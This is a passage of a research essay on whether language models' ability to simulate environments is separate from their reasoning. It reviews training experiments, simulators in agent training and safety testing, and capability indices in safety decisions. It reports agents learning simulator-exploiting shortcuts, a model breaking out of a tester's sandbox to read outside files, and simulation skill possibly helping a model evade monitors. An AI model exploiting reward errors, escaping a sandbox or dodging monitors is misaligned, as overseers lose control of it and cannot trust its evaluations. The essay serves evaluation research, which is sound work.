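| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | +0.3 | +4.9 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.9 | +6.4 | +9.0 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | +0.9 | +7.9 | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +1.1 | +3.4 | +0.8 | −0.9 |

On average, training on the program exercises raised scores by 5.7 points on CRUXEval-O and 1.6 on MATH, while training on the maths data raised them by 0.3 and 3.8. Scores on a second test of output prediction, built from LeetCode programming problems, rose by 3.9 points after the program exercises and 0.4 after the maths data. This is the best evidence so far that developers can train simulation and mathematical reasoning at least partly separately.

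CRUXEval has only 800 functions, so the maths data could have improved simulation by a point or two without a detectable change in the score. OpenMathInstruct-2 was also developed from MATH problems, so some of the gain on MATH may come from familiarity with the benchmark.

The maths data also lowered GPQA scores by about 2 points on average. This may mean that science questions and maths problems need separate kinds of reasoning, but it's at least as likely that this sort of training is narrow whatever the subject, so a failure to transfer isn't enough to show that two abilities are separate.

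The four models' average rose by about a tenth on CRUXEval-O, from 57 to 63, but only from 62 to 63.5 on MATH. If a score is roughly the chance of finding a method times the chance of executing every step, better execution should help on any problem with several steps. The same proportional rise as on CRUXEval-O would have taken the MATH average to 68. Either most of the improvement was specific to programs, or these models already executed their MATH solutions well and mostly failed by choosing the wrong method.

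Some of the benefit extended to other kinds of reasoning. On the eleven of fourteen tests that involve no code, Qwen2.5-Coder's average rose by 2.1 points. None of the four comparison datasets, which had 3.5 to 7.7 million samples each, raised that average by more than 0.5 points. Training only on output prediction, with half as many exercises, raised it by 1.3 points, though the MATH score stayed about the same.

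A strong teacher doesn't seem to explain the gains. Li, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 rewrite the answers in a general question set, and models trained on the rewritten set still did worse than those trained on the program exercises. Overlap between training and test items was negligible on most tests. On the other two, the gains were about the same after removing the overlapping items.

### Whether the exercises teach simulation

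One of the printed exercises gives a recursive function that finds the fewest coins needed to make up an amount, here 25 from coins worth 1, 4 and 7. The function repeatedly compares using the first coin with skipping it. In the explanation that the models learn from, DeepSeek-V2.5 instead tries three 7s and one 4, checks a few combinations with fewer 7s, and answers 4. It reaches the correct answer by solving the puzzle rather than by running the program.

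Including code in the training prompts may not matter much. In one variant, the prompts described each problem in words and left the code out. Qwen2.5-Coder then averaged 56.8 over all fourteen tests, compared with 57.2 with the code. Its CRUXEval-O score was slightly higher without the code (65.3 against 64.9). When the training prompts don't include the rules, the model isn't being trained to follow them, at least not in the sense that EnvSimBench tests.

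About half of DeepSeek-V2.5's first answers were wrong, and the main dataset keeps them. Li, Guo and colleagues also tried replacing the wrong responses with the true outputs and no explanation. The trained model's CRUXEval-O score rose by 2.7 points, but its average over all tests fell by 0.6. So correct answers helped the model predict outputs, while explanations, even wrong ones, seem to have helped on the other tests. These differences are small and come from single training runs, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from them alone.

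*CodeReasoner* (2025) reports more detailed results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these exercises. The model predicted 60.4% of program outputs correctly, but only 48.5% of intermediate states and 40.9% of execution paths. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but this gap is also what we would expect if the model often predicts the output without tracing the program's execution. CodeReasoner's own 7-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning to understand program behaviour, beat it by about 40% on output prediction.

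Training on code may improve reasoning partly because code has an orderly structure, whatever it computes, which is another reason to doubt that simulation explains the improvement. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* describes 3,331 experiments in which researchers disrupted either the structure or the meaning of code before training models on it. Disrupting the structure hurt performance more, particularly on mathematics and coding tests.

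### Practice on self-made programs

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. The model invents its own tasks, and Python checks the answers. Each task leaves out a program, its input or its output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. The training includes no mathematics problems.

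After training, Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5 to 38.4, and its coding version's average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Two of the six tests were AIME papers, on which Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers rose from three to eight out of 60. Training Qwen2.5-7B only on output prediction, the task closest to simulation, raised its mathematics average to 32.0, a gain of 4.5 points compared with 10.9 from the full training.

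These gains are much larger than those from *CODEI/O*, but part of them may have little to do with programs. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, so it hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version averages 37.0 on the same tests, almost as much as the version trained on programs. Any training that teaches a base model to work through a problem and state an answer might produce a similar jump, and the output-prediction run has no control that would rule this out. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.4 points from the full method.

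Zhao and colleagues compare their models with six that other groups trained to write code, whose mathematics averages rose by only 0.65 points. But four of those six started from the instruction-tuned model, which already had the gains that are easiest to make. The two that started from the coding base model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2 from the same starting point. Absolute Zero's advantage is smaller than the headline comparison suggests but still large, and it favours practice at working out what programs do over practice at writing them.

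### From single algorithms to whole environments

Training on exact execution can also be extremely narrow. *The Imitation Game* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 tasks, including adding long numbers and sorting lists. Programs generated the worked solutions, which proceed like a Turing machine, with each step copying the values it needs, performing one small operation and recording the result.

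Training raised accuracy on a recursive task from 3% to 87% when the test inputs were longer than any in the training data. But training on one task did not significantly improve accuracy on other tasks that use the same type of algorithm. The model seems to have learned particular routines rather than how to follow whatever rules a prompt supplies. If skill at one routine doesn't carry over to a related one, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to AIME.

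*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model. Its training data included more than 120 million Python functions with records of how each line changes the program's variables, and three million records of agents working on software. The model scores 94.3% on CRUXEval-O and 76.0% on AIME 2024, so one fairly small model can be good at both predicting what programs output and solving math problems. But it was also trained extensively with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so we can't tell from its final scores which training produced which ability.

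*Qwen-AgentWorld* offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Training on recorded interactions raised the smaller model's simulation score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. Another language model assigned these scores by comparing each predicted reply with the real one.

In a separate run, the team applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model using only terminal sessions. Its score on terminals rose by 14.2 points, and its scores on software engineering, web search and tool calls rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0. The gains outside terminals look like a general simulation skill, unlike the narrow routines that Hua and colleagues found, but the model may have been learning what kind of reply the judge rewards. These gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very quick for a model to learn how search engines behave from terminal sessions.

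The team also tested whether simulation training makes a model a better agent. After reinforcement learning on single predictions, with no tool use, the same model improved on all seven agent benchmarks. It gained 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 6.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 9.0 on a function-calling test that had no counterpart in the simulation training.

One example suggests how this could work. A mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so the model kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After training, it predicted the correct order and fixed the list of recipients. Across the turns where the model stated a prediction, its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

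This is good evidence that simulation training can help with planning actions, but the trained model was compared only with the model before the extra training, so reinforcement learning on something else might have produced part of the gain. Predicting an environment also helps much more directly on agent tasks than on AIME or GPQA, so the improvement may not extend to those tests.

### Cheap gains on EnvSimBench

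Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 6,230 examples from environments that do not appear in their benchmark. Its Config Match score rose from 29.5% to 45.3%, higher than the best large model scored without thinking (42.3%) or with it (43.5%). They also used the small model in place of much larger ones to help generate new environments, and 204 passed the quality check, compared with 191 when they used the larger models. They warn that this check resembles the small model's training data.

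Most of the improvement came from learning to predict when the state stays the same. After training, the model got 63 more items right, and 48 of those were items where the state doesn't change. On the 300 items where it does change, the model went from 67 correct to 82.

The overall score was misleading in a smaller run with 5,000 examples. Config Match rose to 35.0% as the model became better at leaving the state unchanged, but the model also became worse at updating the state, with correct predictions on changing items falling from 67 to 41.

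Adding written reasoning to those 5,000 examples lowered Config Match further, to 30.3%. But when Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the same reasoning raised the score from 31.8% to 33.5%. The effect depended on the training method, so the drop alone does not show that reasoning interferes with simulation. Neither result indicates how well the model would do on AIME.

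The experiment shows that training on a few thousand examples can raise a simulation score, but the effect on reasoning is unclear because the paper reports no reasoning scores for the trained models. The gain may not generalise far to other simulation tasks, since two specialised simulators from other developers did poorly on GlobeBench.

### Whether training for mathematics and code improves simulation

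The maths data in *CODEI/O* consisted of worked solutions to copy, whereas much of the strength of today's reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning. There is less evidence on whether reinforcement learning improves simulation. Zhao and colleagues list three models that other groups trained with it on mathematics alone. The models' scores for writing code rose by 2.0 points on average, but the comparison doesn't include predicting what code returns.

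DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come close to a natural experiment, because they share a base model and R1 had much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. R1 kept a correct running total for far longer than V3, but V3 did much better on tag systems, where both models had to write out every row. One explanation is that reinforcement learning taught R1 to write out its steps without making each step more accurate. R1 may also have lost points on tag systems because of output limits or formatting, as other thinking models probably did.

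Newer general-purpose models don't always simulate better either. On the Qwen team's simulation benchmark, Qwen3.5-35B scored 47.7 and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 42.9. Much of the drop came from tool calls, where the score fell from 57.9 to 43.0. The successor is presumably the stronger reasoner, but much else may have changed between the two versions, so the drop shows only that general progress doesn't guarantee better simulation.

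### What training can say about "orthogonal"

Training experiments bear mainly on separate modifiability. They can't establish zero correlation, which depends on the models that companies actually build.

Training experiments could support specific variance if training on one kind of simulation reliably improved others while reasoning stayed the same. The terminal experiment shows this improvement, subject to the doubt about the judge, but it doesn't test whether reasoning stayed the same.

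The *CODEI/O* comparison partly supports separate modifiability. Program exercises improved output prediction several times as much as they improved MATH scores, and maths data did roughly the reverse. But the program exercises also slightly improved scores on tests without code, so the separation is incomplete in that direction. All four models were small and had little of the reinforcement learning used to train current reasoning models, and that training might have changed how closely the two abilities are linked.

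## What a separate simulation capability would change in evaluation

The training experiments suggest that developers can change simulation and mathematical reasoning at least partly independently of each other. How much this matters to people who rely on benchmark scores depends on which meaning of "orthogonal" applies.

If the correlation were zero, reasoning scores would not help users choose a simulator, and a cheap, weak reasoner would be as likely to simulate well as the best model available. The Turing Machine Bench results count against a zero correlation. If simulation has specific variance, a simulation test measures something that a general index leaves out. If the two abilities are separately modifiable, an update could make a model a much worse simulator without changing its reasoning scores, so users would have to test its simulation again after every update. If strong reasoning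 merely doesn't guarantee strong simulation, reasoning scores can narrow the candidates, but users still have to test those that remain.

The last of these is the weakest claim, and it is enough to justify measuring simulation before relying on it. Suppose both scores follow a bell curve with correlation r. A model in the top half for reasoning is then also in the top half for simulation with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π:

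| Correlation | Chance that a top-half reasoner is a top-half simulator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.88 | 84% |

Wu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.88 for their 12 models. Even with a correlation that high, about one in six of the stronger reasoners would be in the bottom half for simulation. Models in the top half for simulation may not be good enough either. Saban and colleagues found that no model passed 631 of the 1,632 items on GlobeBench, so picking the best model would not have helped with those.

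Anyone with access to the real system can check a simulator directly by recording transitions and comparing the model's predictions with them. If the model gets all n transitions right, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 correct predictions in a row imply an error rate below about 1%, which is still too high for long sessions. For 95% of 50-step sessions to run without an error, the rate has to be about 0.1%, which takes some 3,000 correct transitions to establish. The check is reliable only if the recorded transitions resemble what the agent will actually do.

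### Simulators in agent training

In reinforcement learning, a simulator's mistakes matter most when they change the agent's reward. Suppose a customer-service agent issues refunds through a system that rejects them for customers whose identity hasn't been verified. If the simulator fails to apply that rule and returns "refund issued", it rewards the agent for skipping verification. The simulator may also return the correct reply when the agent verifies a customer, but fail to record the verification. The refund then fails three steps later, and the agent gets no reward despite following the correct procedure.

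Errors like the forgotten flag, where the simulator gives a correct reply but gets the state wrong, were common on EnvSimBench. Liu and colleagues argue that these errors corrupt training without being noticed, but they measured the simulator's errors, not the harm to an agent trained on them.

A simulator's mistakes may often do little harm. Simia, built by Li, Inan and colleagues, invented its customer records and still roughly doubled a small model's score on τ²-Bench. If a simulator's mistakes are random, they add noise to the reward but don't consistently favour any one bad habit.

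Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the agent can learn to exploit them. Saban and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will then optimise the agent's behaviour to suit the simulator's errors instead of the real environment. Suppose the proper refund procedure succeeds 40% of the time, and the simulator wrongly accepts a shortcut 50% of the time. Training favours the shortcut because it earns more reward. If the simulator accepted the shortcut only 10% of the time, training would favour the proper procedure.

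A high average accuracy doesn't rule this out. If 2% of the agent's actions are shortcuts at the start of training, a simulator that gets half of those wrong and everything else right is 99% accurate. Once the agent has learned to take the shortcut every time, the same simulator is 50% accurate. Anyone training an agent this way should therefore keep checking the simulator on the agent's latest behaviour.

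### Simulators in safety testing

Simulators are also useful for testing whether an agent would do something dangerous. ToolEmu, an early example, uses language models both to write the tools' responses and to judge whether the agent behaved safely. Testers risk no real money or files, and they can try tools that nobody has built yet.

An error in the simulated state can make the judge too lenient or too harsh. For example, an agent might delete a folder of old test data and, with it, the only copy of a file that another team uses. If the simulator shows the folder as deleted but the file as intact, the judge will see a harmless clean-up. If the simulator instead shows a loss that the real system would have prevented, the judge will blame the agent for damage it could not have caused.

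Models seem to be worst at simulating side effects of this sort, and safety testers care a great deal about changes that nobody asked for. On GlobeBench, the average success rate was 43.5% when the final action changed nothing and 5.1% when it changed something not named in the action. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because nearly all the items with unnamed changes are also long audits, which are hard for other reasons.

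Models also failed 47% of the GlobeBench items in which the real system returned an error or blocked the action. Some of those failures are wrong error messages or refusals by Claude models, so the figure does not measure how often a simulator would let a forbidden action through, which a safety tester would need to know.

Testing single transitions isn't enough if the verdict depends on the order of events. Making a payment before a manager approves it may be a serious breach, even though the final account balances are the same as if approval had come first. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models keep a small world running as a story unfolded. In one scene, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to get in. A model could leave the gate open, as the story requires, without the courier ever handing over the card. GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek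 V4.1 Flash met about three-quarters of the requirements for what should happen and exist, but only 57% to 63% of those for how events should relate to each other, such as which must come first. Every model was weakest on causal relations.

### When to run real code

If testers can easily run an isolated copy of the real software, doing so is usually better than simulating it with a language model, especially when the reward or verdict depends on the exact state. A program makes the same transition every time and doesn't lose a flag. If no software exists, a language model can write it once, and testers can then run it. EnvScaler's environments, which supplied the items in EnvSimBench, are programs of this kind. A mistake in such a program is also easier to find and fix than an occasional mistake by a model.

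Running real code has its own risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model exploited a weakness in an external tester's sandbox and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. When a language model simulates the environment, it only describes files, so the agent has no real ones to reach. This makes simulation attractive for the most dangerous scenarios. It also suits systems that nobody can copy, such as another company's booking service, and early searches through many scenarios where some false alarms are acceptable.

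Testers can simulate many scenarios with few resources, then repeat a selection with real code. The selection needs to include some runs that looked safe as well as the suspicious ones, because rechecking only suspicious runs can reveal false alarms but not missed harm. If a simulator passes 950 runs and a random 300 of them also prove harmless in the real system, then probably less than 1% of the 950, or fewer than ten runs, are harmful.

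### General indices in safety decisions

A separate simulation ability would also matter to people who never use models as simulators but rely on a general index to forecast what models will be able to do. Ho and colleagues compared one such index, their capability score, with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take people. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. By extending the trend, they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

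A forecast like this helps predict another ability only to the extent that the ability tracks the index. If simulation ability tracks it as loosely as pass rates on Turing Machine Bench tracked reasoning scores, even a perfect forecast of the index would be of little use in predicting how well future models simulate deterministic systems.

Anthropic uses a general index in its safety decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" doubles and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. To track the rate of progress, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.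 The company fits one straight line to earlier scores and another to recent ones, then divides the recent slope by the earlier one.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Most of that range is above 2, yet Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The index prompted a closer look, and after interviewing the people responsible for the gains, Anthropic attributed them to human research. It based its conclusion mainly on the fact that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff in daily use. Anthropic also says that its largest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include, since a different reasonable selection could change the score.

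The scores of three later models show how little a small difference on the index can mean:

| Model | Index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 |

The intervals overlap almost entirely, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests. On CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing faults that Anthropic's engineers had solved, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects this may be a quirk of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tended to investigate more briefly. The cybersecurity gap is more important, and Anthropic would have missed it by relying on the index alone.

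### What an ability outside the index could escape

A large improvement in one narrow ability barely changes a broad index. In a simple average of 200 benchmarks, a rise from 20% to 80% on one of them adds 0.3 points. Anthropic's index is more complicated than an average, but one benchmark among hundreds still has little influence on it. If none of the benchmarks tests the ability, the score may not change at all.

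General capability also affects how thoroughly a company tests a model. Anthropic's policy requires a new risk analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the company ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks because the model "does not push the capability frontier". Anthropic held no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

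This makes sense if dangerous abilities rise with general ability, since Sonnet 5 trailed Anthropic's stronger models on almost all capability tests. A mid-range model that had learned one dangerous skill unusually well would be harder to detect. Automated tests could still reveal the skill, as Sonnet 5 took five in biology and four in cybersecurity, but human trials can find things that automated tests miss. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls automated tests necessary but not sufficient for models in that class.

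Judgements about which model is ahead overall can also change easily. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described it as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. By September, Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index. The difference is well within the margin of error, so both statements may be reasonable, but a rule that depends on which of two such models is ahead would be unreliable.

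Anthropic accepts that a model could speed up AI research through narrow abilities, though it considers this unlikely and expects its staff would notice. That expectation seems plausible for skills researchers use every day, such as writing code, but it is less reassuring for a skill that nobody at the company has a reason to try.

Outside evaluators also use general measures, alongside other evidence. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that its time-horizon estimates inform its impressions of Claude models. To assess Mythos 5.1, it used the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and a few tests of its own. The model was especially strong where it received frequent, objective feedback, and below expert level on tasks that required more judgement. METR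 expects real AI research to depend more than the usual tests do on "foresight, prediction, creating one's own feedback loops".

Foresight about an experiment may be related to the ability to simulate a deterministic system, though the two are different. A model that can work out what a command will do before running it needs less trial and error, and might be better at avoiding a monitor. *Qwen-AgentWorld* found that simulation training improved agents' performance, which gives the idea some support. Nobody has shown that simulation ability makes a model more dangerous than we would expect from its general scores, so the possibility is worth investigating but isn't yet a known gap in safety testing.

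### Whether a weak correlation is information or noise

For people choosing benchmarks, a test that only repeats what an index already measures adds little. *Safetywashing* (2024) combines models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a "capabilities score", then checks how strongly results on safety benchmarks correlate with it. About half of the safety benchmarks often had high correlations, including measures of truthfulness and alignment. Measures of bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had relatively low ones. A company could therefore present progress in general capabilities as progress in safety.

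Used as a rule for choosing tests, this criterion has an obvious weakness, since a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have no correlation with capability. A low correlation is informative only if the test is reliable. If the index itself is free of noise, the share of a test's variance that is repeatable but not explained by the index is

reliability − r².

Both of these invented tests have a correlation of 0.5 with the index:

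| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Variance the index explains | 25% | 25% |
| Repeatable variance outside the index | 0% | 65% |
| Noise | 75% | 10% |

Test A measures only general capability, and does so poorly, while Test B also measures something else. The correlation alone can't distinguish the two. EnvSimBench in thinking mode may be closer to Test A, since its seven scores vary about as much as sampling error alone would produce.

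Some of the repeatable variance could still come from a test's format. Kearns argues that several flawed tests of one ability can together give a good estimate of it, which works best when their flaws differ.

A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be worth keeping. A hospital that needs a truthful model cares how often it makes false statements, and a correlation of 0.9 with a capability index doesn't show whether that rate is low enough. The correlation could also weaken if a developer trained for only one of the two. *Safetywashing* reports significant negative correlations for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weaponization risk. If such a correlation is strong, the test adds little to a ranking of models, because the index already predicts the result well. But it also means the problem gets worse as models improve, which may make the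 test the most important one to keep.

### When a leftover deserves its own test

The best argument against recognising a separate simulation capability is that one index already predicts most scores well. Every benchmark has some variation that the index doesn't explain, and naming a capability for each would produce 38 from Ho and colleagues' dataset alone. GlobeBench already divides simulation into 19 skills. If researchers tested all 38 benchmarks for such variation at the usual 5% level, they would expect about two positive results by chance.

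Each capability added to an evaluation needs tests that someone has to build, run and replace when they become too easy for models. A longer list of scores also makes it easier for a company to advertise whichever looks best. A general index is harder to game in this way and is often enough for a quick comparison.

A reasonable compromise is to add a standard test for a leftover only if the leftover is reliable, recurs across different tests, and would change somebody's decision. For example, Claude models' unexpectedly good results on software repair matter to a company choosing a coding assistant. But Ho and colleagues call them only weak evidence of specialisation, and one benchmark can't show whether the models are better at repairing software or at something peculiar to that test. Similar results on an unrelated repair test would be much stronger evidence.

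Simulation meets some of these conditions. GlobeBench ranks models almost identically on software and business systems, which suggests that its scores are fairly reliable. Recurrence is harder to judge because GlobeBench and EnvSimBench have no models in common. Nobody can therefore check whether the same models do unexpectedly well or badly on both. The results matter to anyone who trains or tests agents in simulated environments, but it's unclear whether they should affect other decisions, such as whether a model needs human trials for dangerous abilities.

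Someone who plans to use a model as a simulator doesn't have to wait for the other conditions to be met. They need to know how often it will be wrong about their system, even if simulation and reasoning turn out to be the same ability.
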